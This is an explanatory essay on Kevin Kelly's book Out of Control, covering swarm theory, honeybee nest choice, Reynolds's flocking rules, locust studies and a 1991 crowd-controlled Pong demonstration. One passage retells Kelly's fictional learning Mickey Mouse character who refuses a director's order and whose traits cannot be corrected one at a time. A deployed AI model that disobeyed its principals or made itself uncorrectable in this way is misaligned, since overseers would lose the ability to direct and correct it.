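# Kevin Kelly's Out of Control and the Idea of the Emergent Hive Mind

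## Kevin Kelly, his 1994 book and what he meant by "out of control"

*Out of Control* (1994) is a popular science book by the American writer and magazine editor Kevin Kelly. Kelly compares beehives, ecosystems, economies, computer networks, small robots and programs that evolve. He argues that in all of them, many simple parts respond to one another and together produce useful behaviour that no part planned. He concludes that people who want machines with the strengths of living things will have to give up some control over them.

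### From the Whole Earth Review to Wired

Kelly was born in Pennsylvania in 1952. He dropped out of the University of Rhode Island after a year, never earned a degree, and spent most of the 1970s photographing remote parts of Asia. According to the *Biography* on his website, he edited the Whole Earth Review from 1984 to 1990. It was a small magazine from the circle around Stewart Brand, whose Whole Earth Catalog had recommended tools and books to the American counterculture since 1968. Kelly also sat on the founding board of the WELL, a public online service that started in 1985 and influenced later online communities. He was executive editor of Wired, a magazine about digital technology and its culture, for seven years from its launch by Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe in January 1993.

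In 1984 Brand and Kelly organised the first Hackers' Conference, which brought programmers together in an old army barracks north of the Golden Gate Bridge. The literary agent John Brockman, who put up part of the money, recalls it in his introduction to Turner (2006), *Stewart Brand Meets the Cybernetic Counterculture*. Fred Turner traces Brand's interest in leaderless systems to his student years at Stanford in the late 1950s, when Brand feared becoming a cog in a Soviet machine or an American bureaucracy. Paul Ehrlich's biology lectures offered him another model, in which populations kept their order through the lives of their individual members, without a leader imposing it. Kelly took up much the same idea three decades later, with far more laboratory work to report.

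Kelly started writing in 1989 and drew on three fields. Cybernetics, which dates from the 1940s, is the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves through feedback. In artificial life, researchers try to reproduce lifelike behaviour in software and robots. The third field, complex systems, is the study of how large numbers of interacting parts produce patterns that none of them contains. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (1995), reviewing *Out of Control* for Technology Review, points out that enthusiasm for unifying such subjects had faded in the 1970s and early 1980s and had only recently come back. Kelly covered the revival as a reporter, and he told the Independent's Cooper James, in *Anthills of the interface*, that he was a "science groupie".

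In the first chapter of *Out of Control*, Kelly is sealed in an airtight glass cottage, a test module at the Biosphere 2 project in Arizona, where plants, microbes, fans and pipes recycle his air and water. Neither the plants nor the machinery alone could have kept him alive. He sees the module as a small model of what is happening everywhere, as machines become biological and engineers reshape living things. Breeders have long reshaped plants and animals, and Kelly counts the milk cow and the garden carrot as human inventions on a par with the steam engine.

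### Vivisystems, emergence and swarms

In *Out of Control*, Kelly uses the word "vivisystem" for any system, living or made, that behaves in a lifelike way. The term covers organisms and ecologies as well as robots, corporations, economies and computer circuits. James adds two viruses to the list, Ebola and a computer virus named Michelangelo. The word groups systems by resemblance, without a test for what qualifies, so it is useful for collecting examples but rather weak for proving anything about them.

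On Kelly's account, the cases all show emergence, in which a whole behaves in ways that none of its parts does or plans. His plainest example in *Out of Control* is a draining sink. When someone pulls the plug, a whirlpool forms and keeps its shape while the water in it keeps changing. Nobody would expect the whirlpool from the chemistry of a single water molecule. Similarly, one grain of sand cannot make an avalanche, and a single molecule in space has no temperature in the usual sense, because temperature is a property of a population of molecules. Kelly stresses that temperature is nonetheless real and that people can measure it precisely, so emergence in this sense involves nothing supernatural.

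Emergence requires many members. Kelly observes that the number of possible interactions among two or more members grows exponentially as members join. Ten members can form 45 pairs and 1,013 different groups of two or more (2¹⁰ − 10 − 1). Twenty can form 190 pairs and more than a million groups. He argues that at some point in this growth, the crowd stops behaving like its members.

Kelly thinks this happens most readily in swarm systems. *Out of Control* describes two ways to organise a large number of parts. A clock or an assembly line is sequential, with each step triggering the next. An ant colony or a brain is parallel, with thousands of things happening at once and no single one deciding the outcome. Kelly says parallel systems have four distinguishing features. Nobody imposes central control, and the units are autonomous, each reacting to nearby conditions by its own internal rules.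 The units are also highly connected, and they influence one another as peers, so effects loop back to where they started. Kelly admits that nobody had yet examined systematically how much each feature contributes. He also says that the pure clock and the pure swarm exist only in theory, because every real system mixes the two.

"Hive mind" is Kelly's name for the apparent single intelligence of a group whose members each follow local cues. The name comes from bees, but Kelly also applies it to termites, neurons and the nodes of an electronic network.

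### Five advantages and five drawbacks

Kelly credits swarms with five advantages over clockwork. They are adaptable, because the whole can persist while some of its parts die or change, whereas a clockwork device copes only with changes its designer foresaw. They are evolvable, because adaptation can shift from the individual to the population. They are resilient, because they have so many duplicate parts that losing one hardly matters. They are boundless, by which Kelly means that growth can feed on itself. Positive feedback, which makes a loudspeaker system screech, can let a swarm use each new structure to build the next. They are inventive, because small causes can have large effects, the combinations of parts are too many to exhaust, and swarms tolerate odd individuals, which give evolution its raw material.

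The claim about evolvability is close to true by definition, because biological evolution needs a population. The claim about resilience is empirical, and it depends on the parts failing independently, a condition Kelly leaves unstated. If three duplicates each have an independent one-in-ten chance of breaking down, all three fail together once in a thousand times. This calculation no longer holds if a fault can pass from one to the next, and a swarm is by definition full of connections that let faults spread. Kelly's own example is the Internet of the early 1990s, which had 17 million computers. It did not go down as a whole, but it could spread worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine.

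Kelly gives the five drawbacks of swarms as much room as their advantages. Swarms are *nonoptimal* because they duplicate effort. A frog, for example, lays thousands of eggs for a couple of surviving young. Market prices reduce such waste but don't eliminate it. Swarms are also *noncontrollable*, because no one is in charge, and *nonpredictable*. Kelly writes that surprise is fun in a video game but would be a national emergency in air traffic control.

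Swarms are also *nonunderstandable*. When thousands of parts affect one another, nobody can say which event set off the result. Kelly notes that people can still use what they don't understand, as they grew and improved tomatoes long before they knew how a tomato cell works. He adds that people are responsible for what they build whether they understand it or not. The last drawback is that swarms are *nonimmediate*. An engineer can switch on a simple machine, but a complex swarm needs time for each layer to settle before the next can rest on it. Kelly expected this to be the hardest lesson for people to learn.

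### The argument for giving up control

Kelly argues in the first chapter that the world of made things has grown so complex that people must turn to living things to learn how to manage it. By 1994, engineers had already carried over some traits of living things, including self-replication, self-governance, limited self-repair, mild evolution and partial learning. Kelly then makes a much stronger claim than that biological methods help. He says that without what he calls "bio-logic", nobody can build a machine that thinks, or any large system that works.

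He then describes lifelike systems, which have no centre to which anyone could send an order. Each part responds to its neighbours, and the effect of any push spreads sideways and returns in altered form. "Wherever the word 'emergent' appears, there disappears human control," he writes, so anyone who builds such a system expecting to control it has misunderstood it.

Kelly concludes that builders must give up some of their control over a machine and instead provide it with guidelines and the means to govern itself. They can still influence it indirectly. A shepherd, for example, moves a flock by sending a dog that wants to chase sheep, and the sheep run because they fear wolves. Kelly calls the places where a small force can have this kind of effect "leverage points", and he thinks an economy, too, allows only slight adjustments from within.

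Kelly's idea of "out of control" is less extreme than his title suggests. In the sixteenth chapter of *Out of Control*, he describes control as a spectrum from total domination to no control at all, and he concedes that "out of control" is "a great exaggeration" of how lifelike machines will behave. He expects them to escape domination but stay open to guidance. He looked for a word for this relation and found none that fit exactly. "Shepherd" and "husband" come close, and "manage", as a parent manages a difficult child, comes closest, though he worries that it implies more oversight than anyone has over a national economy or the Everglades.

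He illustrates the point with a fictional story about Mickey Mouse. In 2001, three young graphic artists turn Mickey into a software character who can walk, fall and show surprise without an animator drawing him. They add a learning module, and Mickey improves with every film. After five years he has developed a temper, and he refuses to walk off a cliff when the director tells him to because he has learned to avoid edges. The programmers cannot remove the temper or the caution, since every trait now depends on the others. Disney puts up with him, much as studios put up with difficult stars. Kelly thinks the drawback would be that the learning that made the character valuable also makes it impossible to correct one fault at a time.

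Kelly does not recommend that trade-off everywhere. He advises "good old clockware" for jobs that demand supreme control and swarmware for those that demand supreme adaptability. Most jobs need some of each, so the best system will usually combine the two. He guessed that builders of autonomous robots would give up some adaptability to keep the robots from going off on their own.

This is sensible advice, but it undercuts his strongest premise. Air traffic control is a large system that works, and by Kelly's own account nobody should want emergent behaviour there. If clockware can run it, then bio-logic is not the only way to build large systems. Kelly can still argue, more modestly, that the more a task requires adapting to things nobody foresaw, the more control its builders may have to give up.

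### The nine laws

The last chapter of *Out of Control* condenses the book into what Kelly calls "The Nine Laws of God", rules for getting something from nothing. He says that they are not the only laws needed, only the broadest and crispest he could find. In plain words they come to this:

1. *Distribute being.* Build the thing out of many small interacting units, and do not look for its life or mind in any one of them.
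2. *Control from the bottom up.* Let overall order come from simple local acts, because fast, widespread change outruns a central authority.
3. *Cultivate increasing returns.* Favour processes in which success makes more success likely, as every use of a language strengthens it.
4. *Grow by chunking.* Begin with a simple system that works and add working modules to it.
5. *Maximize the fringes.* Keep variety alive, along with the remote corners that shelter it, since innovations mostly start there.
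6. *Honor your errors.* Make room for mistakes, because a new method looks like a mistake until it succeeds.
7. *Pursue no optima; have multiple goals.* Be good enough at many things instead of perfect at one.
8. *Seek persistent disequilibrium.* Hold the system between rigidity and collapse.
9. *Change changes itself.* Expect the rules by which the system changes to change as well.

Some of these are easier to test than others. With "Grow by chunking", Kelly predicts that attempts to install a complex organisation all at once will fail, so a single clear success would count against it. "Seek persistent disequilibrium" is harder to disprove, because Kelly says that neither constancy nor relentless change will do and leaves the reader to find the right amount of each. One chapter earlier he had asked whether the "edge of chaos", a fashionable name for the same middle zone, was anything more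 than moderation in all things.

### Few readers in America, many in China

By Kelly's account, the book received very few reviews in the United States. In Kelly (2026), *Still Out of Control*, an essay published 32 years after the book, he attributes this to timing, since the internet had hardly started, few reporters covered technology, and people had forgotten the book by the time the subject became exciting. On a web page at the WELL, Kelly collected praise for the book from the musician Brian Eno, the novelists Bruce Sterling and Douglas Coupland, and Stewart Brand, an old colleague and so not a neutral judge. Fortune magazine recommended it to all executives. Kelly had also kept the digital rights and put the whole text online for free. According to a post on his blog, The Technium's *Still Out of Control* (2021), it was the first book still in copyright to appear free on the web.

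The Chinese edition came out sixteen years after the original, and the story of its translation became part of its publicity. China Daily (2010) reports that a single translator started in May 2008 and had covered only a quarter of the text by the end of the year. Zhao Jiamin, the proofreader, then recruited eight more translators online. The nine discussed terminology in a virtual community and finished in a month and a half, and Zhao unified the tone and style. Zhao called the process a perfect example of Kelly's laws about distributing being and controlling from the bottom up. It looks more like Kelly's part-clock, part-swarm hybrid, because one person chose the translators and had final say over the manuscript.

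Kelly calls the book a best-seller in China and thinks it arrived just as Chinese entrepreneurs were starting to build large systems from scratch. In *The China Tech Canon*, an essay on what Chinese technology founders read, Afra Wang reports that Zhang Xiaolong, who created the messaging app WeChat, made Kelly required reading at its parent company, Tencent. Zhang declared that a product manager who had not read *Out of Control* had an incomplete knowledge structure, and members of the WeChat team carried copies with them. Wang contrasts this with Kelly's "niche American influence" and suggests that Chinese readers warmed to his grand, faintly Daoist picture of the world. The book's reception shows that people building very large networks found Kelly's vocabulary useful, but not that his picture of the world is accurate.

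### Mitchell's objections

Mitchell, who reviewed the book, directed the Adaptive Computation Program at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, and believed that biologically inspired methods were the future of computing. She enjoyed the reporting and called Kelly's excitement contagious, but she thought that it sometimes came at the expense of accuracy and that the book presented the science in sound bites. She objected mainly to the book's philosophy.

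She objected, to begin with, to the idea that swarms obey a logic and a kind of causation of their own. Kelly had written that clockwork causality is understandable while A causing B and B causing A is a mystery. Mitchell replied that she almost knew what he meant, but that the phrasing made the idea sound more revolutionary than it was. A little notation bears her out. Let *a* and *b* be the states of two parts, and let each depend on both of them a moment earlier:

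*a*(t+1) = *f*(*a*(t), *b*(t)) and *b*(t+1) = *g*(*a*(t), *b*(t))

Each cause here comes before its effect, so nothing is circular. With thousands of such equations, running them may be the only way to find the outcome. That is a serious practical difficulty, but it does not require a new logic.

Mitchell was harder on a passage in the second chapter of *Out of Control* in which Kelly presents "the Net" as the emblem of the coming century and credits it with "a power beyond understanding". She translated the passage into plain English: networks consist of many connected parts, people can use them to compute and to model nature, and they are generally hard to analyse mathematically. She found the original paradoxically anti-scientific. The book set out to explain the science of complex systems, whose purpose is to find the mechanism, but it left the impression that enough simple parts, richly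 connected, somehow produce life by magic. Her criticism of the passage is fair, though a little unfair to the chapter as a whole, which also contains the sober remarks about temperature. Kelly does not seem to notice when he switches between the two registers.

Mitchell also worried about what she called an almost religious faith in evolution as the saviour of artificial intelligence. Early promises of thinking machines within ten years had already led people to dismiss the whole field. She thought evolutionary methods were promising but unproven, and that hype could set them back. Kelly had claimed that his nine laws underpin everything from prairies to the growth of a baby elephant. Mitchell granted that they summarised some nice observations, but thought they were the laws of a rather vague god, whereas most of science lies in the details.

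In his Bactra Review piece on *The Self-Organizing Economy*, Cosma Shalizi, a researcher on complex systems, briefly called Kelly's book "much less sophisticated" than the one under review and joked about its typography.

Mitchell also noticed that the hubris was accompanied by admissions of ignorance. In the twenty-third chapter of *Out of Control*, just before the laws, Kelly gives a disarming list of what he does not know. He reports that he tried replacing "emerged" with "happened" in his sentences and that they seemed to work just as well, which made him suspect that "emerged" was essentially meaningless. He knew of three or four mathematical definitions of complexity, but none let him determine whether a cucumber is more complex than a Cadillac. He also asks, without answering, what the downsides of connecting everything to everything might be, a question that bears directly on his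 claim of resilience.

### Kelly's verdict in 2026

Kelly's 2026 essay discusses much of what Mitchell did, though it does not mention her. He finds nothing to retract except typographical errors. His biggest regret is the title, which he considers too negative for a book about "a new kind of para-control" and the good things that come from complex systems, but he never thought of a better one. He otherwise faults himself only for omissions, mainly a chapter on the economy that he abandoned and the lack of material on news and social networks. He would now give several chapters to neural networks.

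Kelly is surprised by how little the book has aged, and he does not take this entirely as a compliment. His examples still work because the field has advanced less than he expected, with deep learning the one big exception. He says nobody understands well how to build systems that raise their own complexity, or knows how to program evolution so that it evolves its own methods. There is also no working measure of complexity, no framework for making artificial life, and no decent theory of why self-sustaining systems endure and grow. People seemed to him to be close to building an AI that could make itself smarter, but they had not done so. Around 1990 he would have bet that at least one of these questions would have an answer by now.

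The admission weakens Kelly's argument more than he acknowledges. His case for giving up control starts from the premise that man-made things must become more biological as they become more complex. Without a measure of complexity, nobody can say how complex a given machine is or when clockwork design stops being enough, so the premise remains a hunch that examples can support but not settle. Mitchell had asked for mechanisms, and by Kelly's own account most of them are still missing.

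He is nevertheless confident that the nine principles "really do work". He supports this briefly, noting that people do build complex things out of simpler things that work, and that Wikipedia succeeded when few had believed it could. Both are real successes for bottom-up growth, but they bear on only two or three of the nine principles. His wording has also softened since 1994, when he wrote that where change is rapid and massive "only a mob can steer". In 2026 he writes that a completely decentralised system may not take its builders all the way to their goal, and that the bottom is usually the best place to start.

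## Bee swarms and simulated flocks

The second chapter of Kelly's *Out of Control*, "Hive Mind", is mainly about honeybees choosing a home and birds turning together, but it also describes a human crowd that steered a simulated plane. Kelly draws a general law from these cases, that nobody can work out how a whole will behave by studying its parts. Biologists have since measured swarms and flocks in much more detail, enough to check his examples and, to a fair extent, the law.

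### The colony as an organism

The entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued in a 1911 essay that an ant colony is an organism in the full scientific sense, because it behaves as a unit, keeps its identity and resists dissolution. He later used the word "superorganism", which Bee Culture's *The Hive Mind* dates to a 1928 book. According to the UC Davis course description *The Honey Bee Superorganism*, Wheeler's definition listed three activities: nutrition, reproduction and protection. This definition is easier to test than Kelly's "vivisystem", since an observer can check whether a group feeds, reproduces and defends itself as a unit.

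Researchers still use the idea. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* takes laws that relate the strength of a stimulus to an animal's response and applies them to a model bee colony, with nest-site quality as the stimulus.

Wheeler meant emergence as a technical explanation, and Kelly stresses that he did not mean mysticism. Kelly admits that the explanation of how a colony arises from its ants was vague in Wheeler's day and still vague in 1994. In his most striking example, he writes that a single bee remembers for six days, while the hive remembers for three months, twice the average bee's lifespan. He does not explain where the hive keeps this memory. If the figures are right, it must lie in something older bees pass to younger ones or something bees leave behind in the nest.

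Kelly marvels that "no one is in control, and yet an invisible hand governs". Biologists can now describe most of how a swarm chooses a nest without a leader.

### How a swarm chooses a nest

A strong honeybee colony reproduces by splitting. In late spring or early summer, the queen leaves with about half the workers, and they settle in a cluster on a branch. A few hundred scouts search for a hollow tree or similar cavity while the rest sit still and save energy. The German zoologist Martin Lindauer noticed in the 1950s that returning scouts dance on the surface of the cluster. Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino describe the rest of the process in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, a 2006 article in American Scientist.

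A dancing scout runs forward while waggling her abdomen, then circles back and repeats the circuit. The angle of the run indicates the direction of the site, and its length indicates the distance. She makes more circuits for a better site. A first dance for an excellent cavity may have 100 circuits or more, and one for a mediocre cavity only about a dozen. Other scouts follow the dance and fly out to inspect the cavity. They dance for it only if they also judge it good enough.

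Each time a scout comes back from her site, she dances about 15 fewer circuits, until she stops. This magnifies differences in quality between sites. A scout who starts with 90 circuits performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in total, while one who starts with 30 performs 30 + 15 = 45, so a threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in the total. Seeley, Visscher and Passino call the relation nearly exponential, though with a fixed drop of 15 the total grows more like the square of the starting number.

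The scouts make the decision at the cavities rather than where they dance. Once about 15 of them are at one site at once, which means that roughly 150 are visiting it, scouts return to the cluster and make a high-pitched piping sound. The other bees respond by warming their flight muscles, which usually takes an hour or more. By then the remaining dances are nearly always for a single site. When they aren't, the swarm takes off but cannot fly away, and it has to settle and start again.

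To test whether this quorum triggers departure, the researchers put out either one good box or five identical boxes together in one spot. With five boxes the scouts spread out, so it took longer for 15 to gather at any one of them. The four swarms they tested left after an average of 442 minutes with five boxes and 196 minutes with one.

Scouts also interrupt one another with stop signals, brief vibrations that a bee usually delivers by butting a dancer with her head. A dancer who receives enough of them stops dancing. Seeley and colleagues (2011) gave two swarms, one at a time, a choice of two identical boxes, and painted the scouts pink or yellow according to which box they visited. While the swarms were undecided, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. After the choice, scouts butted dancers for both boxes about equally.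 Before the decision, 66 per cent of dancers received stop signals when there were two boxes, compared with 26 per cent when there was only one. The signals thus mainly reduce recruitment to the rival site before the decision, and stop recruitment to both sites afterwards.

### How often the best box wins

A swarm could follow all these steps and still choose badly. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how well swarms choose on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has so few trees that the bees had little choice but to use the experimenters' boxes. The experimenters first needed a box that was acceptable but not good. Three swarms preferred a 40-litre box to a 15-litre one with the same small entrance, but accepted the 15-litre box when the experimenters made the larger one worse by widening its entrance.

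In the main experiment, each swarm of about 7,500 bees could choose among one 40-litre box and four 15-litre boxes. Seeley and Buhrman ran five trials and moved the large box to a different position each time. The people counting scouts did not know which box was the large one. The swarms chose the large box in four of the five trials.

If the swarms had chosen at random, the probability of exactly this result would have been 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But five trials give only a rough estimate of how reliable swarms are. A standard 95 per cent interval for the true success rate runs from about 28 to 99 per cent.

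In two trials, the large box won even though scouts had found a mediocre one about four hours earlier. In videos from the preliminary trials, scouts averaged 35 to 38 waggle runs per dance for a 40-litre box and only 13 or 14 for a 15-litre one, which helps explain this result. In the trial that failed, scouts had found the large box but hardly danced for it on the second day, and Seeley and Buhrman could not say why. They also point out that they had judged quality by what bees prefer, and that they were still investigating whether colonies do better in larger boxes.

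Kelly's 1994 account of how a swarm chooses a nest site is broadly correct. The queen does not choose, and better sites do get livelier dances. Kelly also wrote that few bees inspect more than one site, and *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* also reports that most bees visit none and most of the others visit only one.

However, Kelly explained the outcome by increasing returns, with popular sites attracting ever more visitors until the biggest crowd wins. This leaves out part of the mechanism, because with recruitment alone, a mediocre site could win if scouts found it early. Fading dances, independent inspections and stop signals give a better site the chance to catch up. Kelly's phrase "very dumb members" also slightly understates the abilities of the scouts, which assess a cavity on at least six properties.

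### Reynolds's three rules

Kelly's other main example began as a problem in computer animation. Craig Reynolds, who worked at the graphics company Symbolics, wanted to show a flock of birds on screen without plotting every bird's path by hand. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave each simulated bird, or "boid", its own rules instead. At every time step, each boid does the following:

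1. Find the flockmates within a set radius.
2. *Avoid collisions*: request an acceleration away from any that are too close.
3. *Match velocity*: request an acceleration towards their average speed and direction.
4. *Stay near the centre*: request an acceleration towards their average position.
5. Grant the requests in that order until the boid has used up its maximum acceleration, and trim the last one to fit.
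6. Change velocity accordingly, and move.

Suppose a boid is at (0, 0), where the coordinates give distance east and north in body lengths. It is flying east at a speed of 1 and can accelerate by at most 0.6. Flockmate A is at (0, 1), flying east at 1.2, and flockmate B is at (3, 3), flying east at 1.6. The strengths of the three requests below are invented, and the example leaves out Reynolds's weighting by distance, which makes nearer flockmates count for more.

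- A is too close, so the boid requests 0.3 directly away from it: (0, −0.3).
- The flockmates' average speed is 1.4, which is 0.4 faster than the boid. It requests half the difference: (0.2, 0).
- Their average position is (1.5, 2). The boid requests a tenth of the way there, (0.15, 0.2), which has a size of 0.25.

The first two requests use 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 of the allowance. Only 0.1 remains, so the boid trims the third request to (0.06, 0.08). Its total acceleration is (0.26, −0.22), and its new velocity and its position after one step are both (1.26, −0.22). It has sped up and swerved south, although the flock lies to the north. Once it is at a safe distance from A, it can use more of its allowance to rejoin the group.

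The strict order keeps conflicting requests from cancelling each other out. Reynolds had first averaged the requests, which worked "pretty well" until a boid faced an obstacle. If one request was to turn left and another to turn right, the boid flew straight on. The limited view keeps a scattered flock from collapsing inwards all at once, as it did in an earlier version where every boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock.

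Kelly writes in *Out of Control* that penguins animated with these rules in *Batman Returns* jostled "out of anyone's control". No one controlled the jostling, but the animators did choose which way the penguins headed. Reynolds's own program let an animator lead the flock by moving a target ahead of it. This is a good example of the indirect control that Kelly recommends elsewhere in the book.

Kelly also says that biologists, impressed by the program, went back to their films and concluded that real flocks must follow similar simple rules. Reynolds was more careful, calling the success of his simulations hard to measure objectively, and he thought the model suited schools and herds better than flocks of birds. He suggested that biologists could test a theory of flocking by simulating it and comparing the result with a natural flock.

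### What real flocks and swarms do

Reynolds's boids respond to flockmates within a fixed distance, but starlings apparently don't. The field study *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (2007) compared flocks in which the average distance to the nearest neighbour ranged from 0.68 to 1.51 metres. If starlings responded to every bird within a fixed range, a bird in the densest flock would respond to about eleven times as many neighbours as one in the sparsest, since (1.51 / 0.68)³ ≈ 11. The measurements instead showed that the number of neighbours stayed constant and the range was longer in sparser flocks.

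*Active Matter* (2010), a review of research on groups of self-moving units, says each bird responds to its five to seven closest neighbors, which lets a flock thin out without losing its coherence. This is useful for starlings because their density varies greatly from flock to flock and has no typical value, according to *An empirical study of large, naturally occurring starling flocks* (2008). A flock of boids would break up if its members spread out beyond the set radius within which they respond to each other.

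Other research has cast doubt on velocity matching. Physicists usually describe collective motion with the Vicsek model, in which each individual turns towards the average direction of its neighbours, with some error. The errors dominate in a sparse group but average out as the group gets denser, and the model predicts a sudden change from disorder to moving in the same direction. A 2006 laboratory study of young desert locusts seemed to confirm this.

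Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts* (Science, 2025). In Kenya in 2020, they clipped the antennae of some locusts and painted over the eyes of others, then returned them to marching bands. Locusts that could not smell still marched with the band, but blinded ones went in random directions.

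The team then let real locusts walk freely inside a virtual swarm and independently varied its density and its order (how well the virtual locusts were aligned). Over 421 trials, the real locusts strongly followed well-ordered swarms even when these were sparse, and density made no significant difference. The researchers also re-analysed the 2006 data and found no effect of density there either.

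In their most telling test, they placed each locust midway between two virtual bands marching in the same direction. Most headed for one band or the other, at right angles to the march, whereas a locust that copied its neighbours' direction should have marched with them.

Sayin and colleagues explain this with a "ring attractor", a model in which nerve cells form a ring and each position on it represents a direction. Every visible neighbour excites the part of the ring that matches its direction. Nearby cells reinforce one another and distant ones suppress one another, until a single patch of activity remains and sets the locust's course. The model predicts that a locust will walk between two neighbours that are close together, but pick one if they are beyond a critical separation. Real locusts did the same when following two virtual ones.

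Christina Kurzthaler, a physicist outside the team, told Physics Magazine that adding decision-making to such models is promising (Wright, 2025). The result is about marching insects, though, and does not show that birds ignore their neighbours' direction.

In *Bearing, heading and the perceptual geometry of collective motion*, Salahshour (2026) argues that an animal that only steers towards a neighbour, but perceives its position with a slight delay, can seem to copy the neighbour's direction at some distances and oppose it at others. Measured alignment therefore doesn't prove that animals follow an alignment rule. In recordings of schooling fish, a response to neighbours' orientation appeared with one method of measuring turns but not with another, and the pigeon data were inconclusive. Simulated groups without any direction-matching rule still formed schools, bands and rotating mills.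 Salahshour also worked on the locust study, so this paper does not independently confirm it.

All this undermines Kelly's inference from Reynolds's program to real flocks. If several sets of rules produce much the same flock, we cannot tell from a convincing animation which set the animals use. Iain Couzin, the senior author of the locust study, also says in the Max Planck Society's *Rewriting the rules of locust swarms* that inferring the rules from group motion is notoriously hard, because each animal influences the others while they influence it.

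### Kelly's "universal law"

In *Out of Control*, Kelly calls it "a universal law of vivisystems" that no computer, mathematics or philosophy can reveal the pattern that emerges from a system's parts "without actually playing it out". He adds that there are no shortcuts to finding out what a complicated nonlinear equation does.

Kelly is largely right about exact prediction. Reynolds described his flocking model as "completely deterministic and repeatable", yet he could not tell from the rules and starting positions how a simulation would go. Real swarms are harder to predict because, unlike the model, they may not repeat themselves. Nobody foresaw that one of Seeley and Buhrman's five swarms would neglect the best box, and that swarm might have chosen differently on another day.

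Predictions about what swarms generally do are a different matter. *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* describes nest choice with four rates. Uncommitted scouts discover a site at rate γ, committed scouts abandon it at rate α and recruit others at rate ρ, and scouts for rival sites inhibit one another at rate σ. Take two equally good sites. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of scouts committed to each, and *u* the uncommitted share, so that *a* + *b* + *u* = 1. Then:

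d*a*/dt = γ*u* − α*a* + ρ*au* − σ*ab*

d*b*/dt = γ*u* − α*b* + ρ*bu* − σ*ab*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the rate at which one site's lead changes:

d(*a* − *b*)/dt = (ρ*u* − α)(*a* − *b*)

A small lead therefore grows if ρ*u* is greater than α, and shrinks if it is smaller. Suppose the swarm is tied, with *a* = *b* = *x*, and neither share is changing. Setting the first equation to zero and dividing by *x* gives ρ*u* − α = σ*x* − γ*u*/*x*. Without stop signals, σ is zero and the right-hand side is negative, so any small lead shrinks and the swarm stays split. If stop signals are strong enough that σ*x*² exceeds γ*u*, a small lead grows and the tie breaks.

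This conclusion about the whole swarm follows from rules for individual bees by a few lines of algebra. Although the equations are nonlinear, nobody has to run a hive or a computer to reach the result, so Kelly's claim is false as a universal law. However, the algebra treats the scouts as smooth averages and cannot be used to predict which of the two sites will win.

Simulations predict more, although Kelly could fairly reply that running a simulation is also playing the system out. In American Scientist, Seeley, Visscher and Passino describe a model swarm in which they varied the bees' behaviour. A quorum of 15 to 20 bees gave the best compromise between speed and accuracy, and real swarms use 10 to 20. This compromise also required dances to shrink by 15 to 20 circuits per visit, close to the 15 they had observed. When dances faded more slowly, the model swarm often reached a quorum at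 several sites at once. The researchers already knew the real values, so the match is weaker evidence than a blind prediction would be. The locusts' sudden switch from walking between two neighbours to following one is stronger evidence, because the model's prediction could easily have failed.

Kelly's law is useful as advice to study the group as well as the individual. A scout gives the stop signal by butting a dancing bee, so a biologist who studied only isolated bees would probably never discover it. Seeley's team found its role in nest choice by filming scouts on a swarm, and modelers could write down the term σ*ab* only after that.

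## The auditorium that played Pong in 1991

Kelly's "Hive Mind" chapter opens with bees, then turns to a human crowd. In 1991, just under 5,000 visitors to a computer graphics conference in Las Vegas jointly played the video game Pong, drew numbers and flew a simulated plane. Loren Carpenter (1947–2025), a founding employee of the animation studio Pixar, ran the demonstration. The demonstration is easier to examine than a swarm of bees because Carpenter built the system and later described it in a patent.

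### How 5,000 people shared one control

SIGGRAPH (1991), the conference's organiser, listed the event as "Audience Participation" on the programme of its computer animation show, the Electronic Theater. In the catalogue entry, *Audience Participation*, Carpenter invited people "to be a pixel" in an experiment never tried before. He had only five months to invent the system and get it working. Carpenter and his wife Rachel explain in *Alles Spiel* (1994) that flashlights would have cost too much and wiring every seat was out of the question. They settled on paint sticks with reflective tape, red on one side and green on the other.

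Carpenter (1993), in *Method and apparatus for audience participation by electronic imaging*, sets out how the system works:

1. A lamp next to a video camera lights the audience, and the tape reflects the light straight back to the camera.
2. Before the show, the computer works out where each seat appears in the camera's picture and marks off a small cell around it.
3. During the game, it adds up the red and green light in each cell and records that person as showing red, green or nothing.
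4. It combines the results for each section of the audience and uses them to move something on the screen.
5. The audience watches the screen and decides which side of the wand to show next.

For Pong, a simple form of electronic table tennis, the left half of the room controlled the left paddle and the right half the right one. Kelly writes in *Out of Control* that a paddle moved as the average number of red wands on its side rose or fell. The crowd played "a reasonably good game" from the start, and when Carpenter sped up the ball, the players adjusted within a second or two. Kelly gives no scores, and because both sides were crowds, nobody could tell how well a single good player would have done against them.

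Carpenter then showed a map of the seats with a circle on it and asked the audience to make a green "5" inside the circle. People who thought their seats were part of the 5 turned their wands to green. Once a rough 5 was visible, people along its blurry edge could decide whether to be part of it, and the figure sharpened. The crowd then formed the digits from 4 down to 0, almost as fast as Carpenter could call them out.

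In Pong, the computer averages thousands of wands into one number, so no single wand matters much. The digit game has no average, and each person has to get one particular spot right. This makes it closer to Kelly's idea of a swarm, in which order comes from many local adjustments.

### Why an average can be steadier than its members

Suppose each of *N* people makes an error of typical size σ (the standard deviation), that the errors are as often too high as too low, and that they are independent. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of all the errors has a variance of *N*σ² and a typical size of σ√*N*. Dividing by *N* gives the typical error of the average:

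σ√*N* / *N* = σ/√*N*

A hundred times as many people therefore make the average ten times as accurate.

The wands complicate this a little, because each person can show only one of two colours. Suppose the height of the paddle matches the share of red wands, and the ball is heading for a point 60 per cent of the way up. If everyone shows red because the paddle should be higher, it goes to the top and misses. The team needs about 60 per cent of its members to show red. If each of *N* members does so independently with a probability of 0.6, the typical error in the share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / *N*). This is about ten percentage points for 25 people and about one for the 2,500 or so people in half the auditorium, so a big crowd can hold a paddle much steadier than a small one.

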